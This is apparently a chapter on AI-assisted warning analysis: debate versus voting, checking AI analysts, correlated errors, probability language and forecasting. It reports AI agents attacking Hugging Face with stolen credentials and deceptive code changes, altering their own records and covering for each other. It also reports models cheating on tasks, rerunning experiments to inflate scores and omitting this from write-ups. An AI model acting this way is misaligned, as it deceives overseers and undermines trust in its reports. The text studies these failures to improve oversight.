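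The experts' explanations came fourth overall, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all three. In safety investigations, the category closest to warning work, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the experts. The judge rated how well grounded, varied and useful the explanations looked, not whether they were true. An AI system also extracted the experts' explanations from finished documents, which may have left out ideas the investigators considered and dropped. Even so, a service that asks two or three models for explanations before showing them its own list will probably get some that its staff missed. When Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents structured analytic techniques, some models improved and others did not.

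Software can fill in the matrix too. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system that searches a set of documents for evidence on rival claims and marks how each item bears on each claim. In its intelligence example, an analyst compares two five-year judgments about dependence on China. From the completed matrix and the sources, the analyst can see that the answer depends on how fast the United States and its allies can expand their own processing and magnet manufacturing. This is a good use of a matrix because the analyst learns what to watch. The evaluation consisted of worked scenarios and expert feedback, so it did not measure how often the system marks a cell wrongly or whether analysts reach better conclusions with it.

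A model's ratings may also depend on how the question is worded. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis, first with neutral instructions and then with pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed by pressure. A minister who asks "Was it theft?" might therefore get a different matrix from one who asks "Why did the run stop?", and choosing the model with the best benchmark scores may not help. An inexpensive check is to run the same documents through the model several times, with wording that favours a different hypothesis each time, and to distrust any rating that changes.

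### Should AI models debate?

In AI debate, several models (or copies of one model) answer a question separately, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. This seems an easy way to get both a devil's advocate and a panel of analysts. Early studies reported large gains, but they usually compared a debating group with a single model answering once. It is fairer to compare the group's answer with the most common answer from models that respond the same number of times without debating.

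*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made that comparison with 23 small models. On four sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, a single model averaged 80.4% correct. Three copies debating for three rounds scored 84.4%, and a vote among nine separate answers scored 84.8%. Debate processed 3.4 times as much text as voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of the gains from debate to majority voting.

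Debate between models sometimes makes their answers less accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small model solved 24.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems in a single attempt, 48.3% when it reviewed its own work alone, and 20.7% after debating with copies of itself. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that on common-sense questions, a vote taken after debate was always less accurate than one taken before it. This is consistent with Ferreira and colleagues, who found that debate on the same kind of question did better than a single model but worse than voting.

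The reason seems to be much the same as in a human meeting. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents who began in a correct majority ended correct more than 97% of the time, while those in a wrong majority often failed to correct themselves, especially the weaker models. Mixing different models helps somewhat. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong initial majorities, against 43% for teams of identical models, but they still did about one percentage point worse than a vote among the same models. Giving each copy a different personality lowered accuracy, although the personalities were reasoning styles, some of them eccentric, and none was a proper devil's advocate.

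These studies mostly used small models and questions with one known answer. The strongest models of late 2026 may argue better, and multiple-choice tests don't resemble questions such as why a company halted a training run. For now, the evidence favours collecting separate estimates from several models and averaging them, as with the fifty analysts. The models will share some errors, as the nine AI judges did, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement among the same number of independent estimates.

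Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found the clearest benefits from debate when participants knew different things, so debate may be more useful in such cases. For the halted training run, one agent might have read the power data and another the staff's public posts. A single exchange between them might be enough, since nearly all the benefit that Ferreira and colleagues measured came from the first exchange.

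## Handing analysis to AI agents and checking their work

In the summer of 2026, three people investigated what roughly 1,200 AI agents had done around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, and they left most of the reading to other AI agents. They published a long description of their method and its failures, which is useful to anyone planning a similar investigation.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. If a typical transcript held two million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 133 hours to read one and nearly 90 working years to read them all. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do this work, often with one agent managing several layers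 of sub-agents. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free model time from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The main tool was a sweep, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, listed the most relevant entries, explained each and scored its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-scoring entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up its findings. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, on subjects such as deceiving people and tampering with records. One sweep looked for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. The investigators read selected passages themselves, mostly ones an agent had picked out. For three of the sweeps, they didn't have time to take in much of the final analysis.

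The investigators' most useful check was on the data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an agent look for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent could trace only three of those to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later traced six, so the agent had missed some. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the original transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. The investigators learned only after this that agents had successfully altered some of their own records.

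In a new sample of 100 messages, an agent found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite support this, since one unattributed message in 100 is compatible with up to 4.7% of all messages having come from other agents. The check also relied on the AI analyst whose work was being checked.

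### What worried the investigators

The investigators worried first about errors that nobody had caught. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered records entirely. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts with alterations but still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

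The AI did better on a task where the investigators could measure the result. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so agents helped build a method for estimating it from the points where an agent had checked a clock. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them, making about 139,000 predictions in all. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The known times came in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the method is in the stretches between them. Nobody could run a similar test on a judgment such as "this agent was trying to deceive someone".

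The second worry was GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent running the same model review the episode, it suggested that the first had *overstated* the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board. The review therefore moved the account further from the truth. Reading more transcripts would not cancel out a bias like this, because the bias would skew most of the summaries in the same direction.

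The third worry was that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, might be lying. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, so it had already taken part in activity it recognized as out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues also feared that reading about agents who helped one another might prompt it to do the same. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught any.

There were other reasons to be wary of this model. METR (2026) had tried to measure how long a task, in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Cheating to pass a test is quite different from covering up for other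 agents, since nobody was scoring the analysis. Still, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) could have repeated part of the work on OpenAI's computers without that conflict of interest.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written something better calibrated. They also say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Both statements are plausible. Without AI, three people would realistically have read a few dozen passages and guessed about the rest. They would have made fewer false statements but understood the incident much less well.

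An AI analyst can also mislead without stating anything false. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each tried to invent a new way of training models. Neither model's method came close to a recent human one. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but hardly mentioned the existing work behind them. Checking each sentence of the write-ups would have revealed few errors, and the researchers had to read the transcripts to discover the problem.

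### How Hugging Face read its own logs

Hugging Face had used AI on the same incident a few weeks earlier, without knowing whose agents had attacked it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts its security alerts helped reveal the intrusion. Staff then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to rebuild the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

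The staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. A warning service that studies hacking or biological weapons should expect the same filters to block its requests, probably when it is busiest.

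A later, fuller reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the material the attackers had encoded. Hugging Face inferred from this record that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face presented its view as an inference, and it was a sensible one to draw from a log of commands. A better AI analyst might not have corrected it, because the evidence about motive was at OpenAI.

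### Agents that leave the checking to one another

One way to try to catch an AI agent's mistakes is to use a team of agents that check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

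With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Good behaviour by a model working alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team, and so is a team's good result on a different task.

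The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. Each agent did its own part and treated the whole as another agent's job, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility, after research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

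Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what a safe system had to do and make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and another Anthropic model labelled the behaviours. The same explanation fitted the news task less well. The tasks also involved building things rather than analysing records. Even so, a tree of sub-agents that each read a batch of transcripts could fail in the same way. Each agent may read its batch carefully while none checks whether the combined report is true, so it would be sensible to give one agent that job and the power to reopen any batch.

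### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

Using a different model as the checker may not catch the first model's errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

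Later studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

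In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models, including more recent ones, to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for dependent sources given earlier, the three together are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight ones, at about 0.07.

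These figures make it possible to estimate what a second checker adds. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first model gives 1,000 verdicts, each a choice between two answers, and gets 80 wrong. The table shows roughly what happens when a second model judges the same questions and a person checks every disagreement. The error rates and correlations in the last two rows are close to those that Hossain and colleagues measured.

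| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Mistakes exposed (of 80) | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, with independent errors (imaginary) | 8% | 0 | 74 | 147 |
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 32 | 65 |
| A small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 44 | 348 |

The second leading model misses 60% of the first one's mistakes. The small model exposes more of them, even though it is wrong a third of the time, but it leaves the person with more than five times as many disagreements to settle. The better choice depends on how much human time is available and how bad a missed error would be.

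Using a model from another developer to check an agent's work doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of open-weight models that judged the same claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered about as much as the similarity of their errors.

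Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that is easy to run and needs no answer key. The user asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both "the agent acted before the alert" and "the agent acted after the alert" must be wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, they share an error. The test can't expose models that are consistently wrong, and agreement between those models is the most convincing.

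### What people miss when they check a machine

People who check AI analysis can be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Many of the officials who will read AI-written warnings probably know a little about AI, so they may trust the warnings too readily.

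The participants were ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake. Few experiments of this kind have been done on serving intelligence analysts. Doctors may be the best substitute, since they also judge ambiguous evidence professionally. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

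Advice from language models has a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnose six written cases with help from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, so the training did not fully protect them from the errors.

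People checking work are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Some of these misses were hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the effect disappeared when people could take back an answer, although many misses remained in later experiments with harder images.

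Reading a report is different from searching an image, but a person who has just approved 99 correct summaries in a row is in much the same position as those volunteers. If so, making the AI analyst more accurate also makes its human checker less alert, and part of the gain is lost. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets, and feedback after each answer, reduced misses. A warning service could similarly slip known errors into the material its reviewers check and tell them afterwards which ones they missed.

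### A procedure for checking

A service can combine these findings into a routine for any long report that AI agents have written.

1. Split the report into separate claims, each with a link to the raw record behind it. Check every claim that the main conclusion depends on, then use a random number generator to draw 60 of the others.
2. Give a person the raw record and a neutral question, without the AI's answer. "What did this agent do on the afternoon of 11 July?" is better than "Confirm that this agent joined the attack."
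3. Put the same question to a different model, also without the first model's answer.
4. Compare the three answers, and have a second person settle any disagreement.
5. Draw a second random sample from the raw record itself, and see whether the report deals correctly with what is there.

The last step is necessary because checking the report's claims doesn't reveal what the report leaves out. Even if every sentence about deception had been accurate in the draft before the tampering sweep, that draft would still have left out the altered records.

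The second step takes time, because the person has to work out an answer instead of approving one. It is useful because someone who has already seen the AI's answer tends to look for evidence that fits it, so their approval adds little independent evidence. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record their own view first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its findings straight away. This happened whether the AI was right or wrong, so a blind check also produces some mistaken objections, and someone has to settle the disagreements.

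If all 60 random claims are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% by the 3/n rule given earlier, because at that rate, 60 correct claims in a row would happen about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a report with 2,000 claims, that could mean nearly 100 false ones. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the service would need about 300 checks with no errors. If it finds two errors in the 60, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

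These limits assume that the checker recognises every error. If the checker misses 30% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did with the rarest targets, the true error rate could be as high as about 7% even when the checker finds no errors in a sample of 60. The limits also treat all claims as equally important, but fifty errors about whether agents deceived people could reverse a finding, while fifty about the exact times of messages may be harmless. It's therefore better to draw a separate sample for each main finding, even if that means fewer findings.

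Checks can also correct a count. Suppose a sweep of 1,300 transcripts flags 700 as taking part in an attack. A person reads 60 of the flagged transcripts and finds that 6 took no part, then reads 60 of the other 600 and finds 3 that did. The best estimate is then

700 × 54/60 + 600 × 3/60 = 630 + 30 = 660

The two kinds of error partly cancel here, but they won't always. If the sweep had flagged only 100 transcripts, the same error rates would change that count to 150.

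At half an hour each, 60 checks would take one person about four days. The three investigators at OpenAI had 18 working days between them, so checking one sample would have used more than a fifth of their time. They could not easily have postponed the checks, because they worked with the transcripts on OpenAI's premises. When they wrote up their work afterwards, they found they had lost track of which agent one of their quotations came from.

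## Stating how likely a danger is and scoring the record

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

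Vague wording can also mislead a decision-maker. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The officers who assessed the plan had put its chances at around 30%, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five bands, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They used "possible" only for things nobody could give odds on, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision. Kent himself was not quite consistent, since his chart puts "probably not" at about 30%, but he told readers that "unlikely", which he lists as a synonym, meant 25%.

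### Probability words and confidence levels

The American and British governments now tie words for likelihood to numbers. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI). The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

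| US term | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
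| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which could cause trouble when the two governments issue a joint warning about AI.

The bands are also too wide for some decisions. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to halt all its tests, the threshold for acting was about 17%. "Very unlikely" covers both 6%, when the tests should continue, and 19%, when they should stop. The problem is worse with "remote", because many catastrophic dangers fall in that band and a reader can't tell whether the analyst meant 1% or 4%, which may call for very different responses. The British government prefers words because it reasonably worries that a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence justifies, but an analyst can deal with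 that by writing "about 55%" or giving a range.

Both governments also rate how well founded the estimate is, on a separate scale of high, moderate or low confidence. British analysts set the level by considering their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

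Suppose two analysts each estimate a 10% chance that someone has stolen a developer's model. One has studied the access logs and the history of similar alerts, and the other has a single anonymous email. The two estimates should lead to the same action if the developer must decide immediately. But if the developer can wait a day, the analyst with the email should use it to look for more evidence, because that analyst's estimate could easily change.

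A 2019 paper from NIU, the US intelligence agencies' university, describes years of confusion about confidence levels. Agencies disagreed on the criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". In one of the paper's examples, analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then say they have low confidence in this judgment. The pairing makes no sense because an honest estimate must equal the average of the estimates the analyst expects to hold after seeing more evidence. If the estimate is 97%, the chance that new evidence will cut it to 50% can be at most 6%. An analyst who thinks such a fall is more likely than that should give an estimate below 97%.

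Attaching low confidence to an estimate makes more sense when the probability is low, because a small change in it can matter a great deal. For example, a 3% estimate could have a 30% chance of rising to 10% and a 70% chance of falling to zero, and the reader of a warning should know that.

In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned about AI hacking: "The timeline is not years, it is months". A rewrite can add a lot to this warning. The figures and evidence in this version are invented.

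> It is very likely (about 85%) that by 31 December 2026 a model on general sale will take over a simulated company network without human help in a government test. It is unlikely (about 25%) that by the same date an attack using such a model will stop a hospital, bank or power company in our countries from operating for a day or more. We have high confidence in the first estimate because two unreleased models have already passed similar tests. We have low confidence in the second because it depends on criminal groups we know little about. We would raise the second estimate sharply if we saw those groups buying access to these models in bulk.

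The rewrite separates what the models can do from what people will do with them. If no disaster has happened by January, a reader can check that the agencies considered this the more likely outcome. The agencies lose some flexibility, because anyone can now check whether they were right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur. But if 40% of the events in question usually happen, someone who answers 40% every time will be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events are more likely. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't, which researchers call discrimination.

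The Brier score measures both. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The table scores two imaginary forecasters on five imaginary events.

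| Event, within three months | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Overconfident forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer discloses a break-in by its agents | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A stolen model appears online | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| A developer delays a release over safety | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| An agent's action causes a death | No | 20% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.0001 |
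| A developer halts all its testing | No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.108 | | 0.164 |

The overconfident forecaster did better on four of the five events but still lost, because one confident mistake drew a larger penalty than all the cautious forecaster's errors combined. If the developer had halted its testing, the overconfident forecaster would have won with a score of 0.004 against 0.148. Five forecasts are far too few to tell which forecaster is better.

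Over many forecasts, honesty is the best policy. If an analyst believes the chance is p but states f, the score they should expect is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is zero only if f equals p. An analyst who believes the probability is 70% but writes 95% to sound decisive adds 0.0625 to their score on average.

The Brier score is much less helpful for rare dangers. The monitor described earlier flags 18 of the 20 dangerous runs in every 10,000, along with 499 harmless ones. A forecaster who ignores the monitor and always says 0% will score 0.0020. One who uses it correctly, saying 3.5% for flagged runs and 0.02% for the rest, will score 0.0019. The scores are almost identical, although only the second forecaster has a useful warning of 18 dangerous runs. A warning service therefore needs to publish its misses and false alarms as well as its Brier score.

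### The record of intelligence analysts

Few intelligence services keep such a record. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages into two of its main product lines, in what a CIA history calls an "experiment". According to NIU, the agency later ended the experiment.

The best evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. Internal drafts of the reports included a numerical probability for each forecast, and two outside experts judged what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Giving every forecast the overall frequency of the events as its probability would have scored 0.240.

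The analysts were somewhat underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their work to sceptical managers and readers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 scorable forecasts, again found that analysts were well calibrated but underconfident.

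The study could score only about two-thirds of the analysts' 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of the rest, some used words such as "could" or "might", which the analysts had thought too imprecise to express as a number, and others were too loosely worded to tell whether they had come true. Treating the forecaster as undecided in the first group, or the outcome as undecided in the second, still gave average scores below 0.10, so these omissions don't explain the good result.

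But most of the forecasts were not about rare events. The published figures imply that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened. The study corrected for underconfidence by moving each forecast to a more extreme value (75% became 90%, for example), which reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The same rule changed every 10% to 0%. That improves the average score, but a warning service can't simply borrow such methods from ordinary forecasting, because changing 10% to 0% would delete a warning that somebody might have needed to act on.

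### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions that resolve within months, though they did not a year earlier. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with questions from prediction markets and from economic and other data.

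By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The comparison's main weakness is that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare people and models that answered different questions, and acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

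Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this weakness. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also makes the more damaging point that ForecastBench shows models the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten the price it was given. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, but it couldn't do this for most of the dangers that a warning service watches, because nobody runs a market on them.

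The forecasting site Metaculus provides a better comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the outcome. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the people won.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
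| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a plausible range of −4.9 to +2.4 for the true spring score. Individual people still have a slight edge. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1, much worse than the best ten, so averaging helps less if most of the forecasters are weak.

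In another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks models are now close to matching the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with them. He works with a company that builds such systems, but the leaderboard is public.

These contests ask questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A warning service can use systems like these today for the many ordinary questions that are part of a warning, such as whether a company will release a model by March. The systems cost far less than a panel of experts and can update their answers daily.

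### Why automated analysts sound too sure

A model can learn overconfidence from the way people grade it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 30% sure should guess, because guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Training on such tests therefore rewards guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, answering would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 75% sure. People who rate answers may also prefer those that sound certain. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model's confidence on a set of exam questions matched its accuracy closely before the final stages of training and much less closely afterwards.

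Asking a model the same question repeatedly can add to the problem. A service might run a model twenty times, get "theft" nineteen times, and report a 95% chance of theft. But the nineteen runs share the same training and usually the same documents, so their agreement mostly measures how consistent the model is. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and that answer is wrong for one question in five. Its runs will always agree completely, but the accurate figure is 80%, which the service can find only by comparing the model's answers with known outcomes.

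Uncertainty also disappears when one agent summarises another's work. Suppose five agents work in sequence on a leaked log:

1. The log is genuine.
2. The agent in it is the developer's new model.
3. The agent reached the internet.
4. It did so deliberately.
5. It would do so again after release.

Each agent is 90% sure of its own step, assuming that the earlier ones are right. The chance that all five are right is

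0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

If each agent passes on its conclusion without the 90%, the last one will report 90%, through the same layering that misled analysts about Iraq. For the whole chain to be 90% reliable, each step would have to be about 98% reliable. The final claim might be true even if an earlier step was wrong, so its probability could be higher than 59%. For example, the model could be inclined to escape even if the log was forged. If the claim would be true in a tenth of the cases where an earlier step was wrong, its probability would be 63%. Each agent should pass on its probability and its reasons, and one agent or an ordinary program should do the multiplication.

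Readers then add some overconfidence of their own. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and they trusted longer explanations more even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warning service could therefore fix the length of its explanations and choose the words for uncertainty to match the numerical probability, rather than leave both to the model.

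The forecasts themselves can be corrected in several ways. In one large tournament, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3%, and training and teamwork together reduced the excess to 1%. Developers of AI systems often fit a curve to past forecasts and outcomes, then use it to adjust new forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that this improved the systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Many successful developers also keep their systems' forecasts within limits, such as 5% and 95%. Among prizewinners in a survey, those who did so tended to score higher, though this is only a correlation.

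Both corrections need care when the danger is rare. One simple adjustment raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = (old odds)^a

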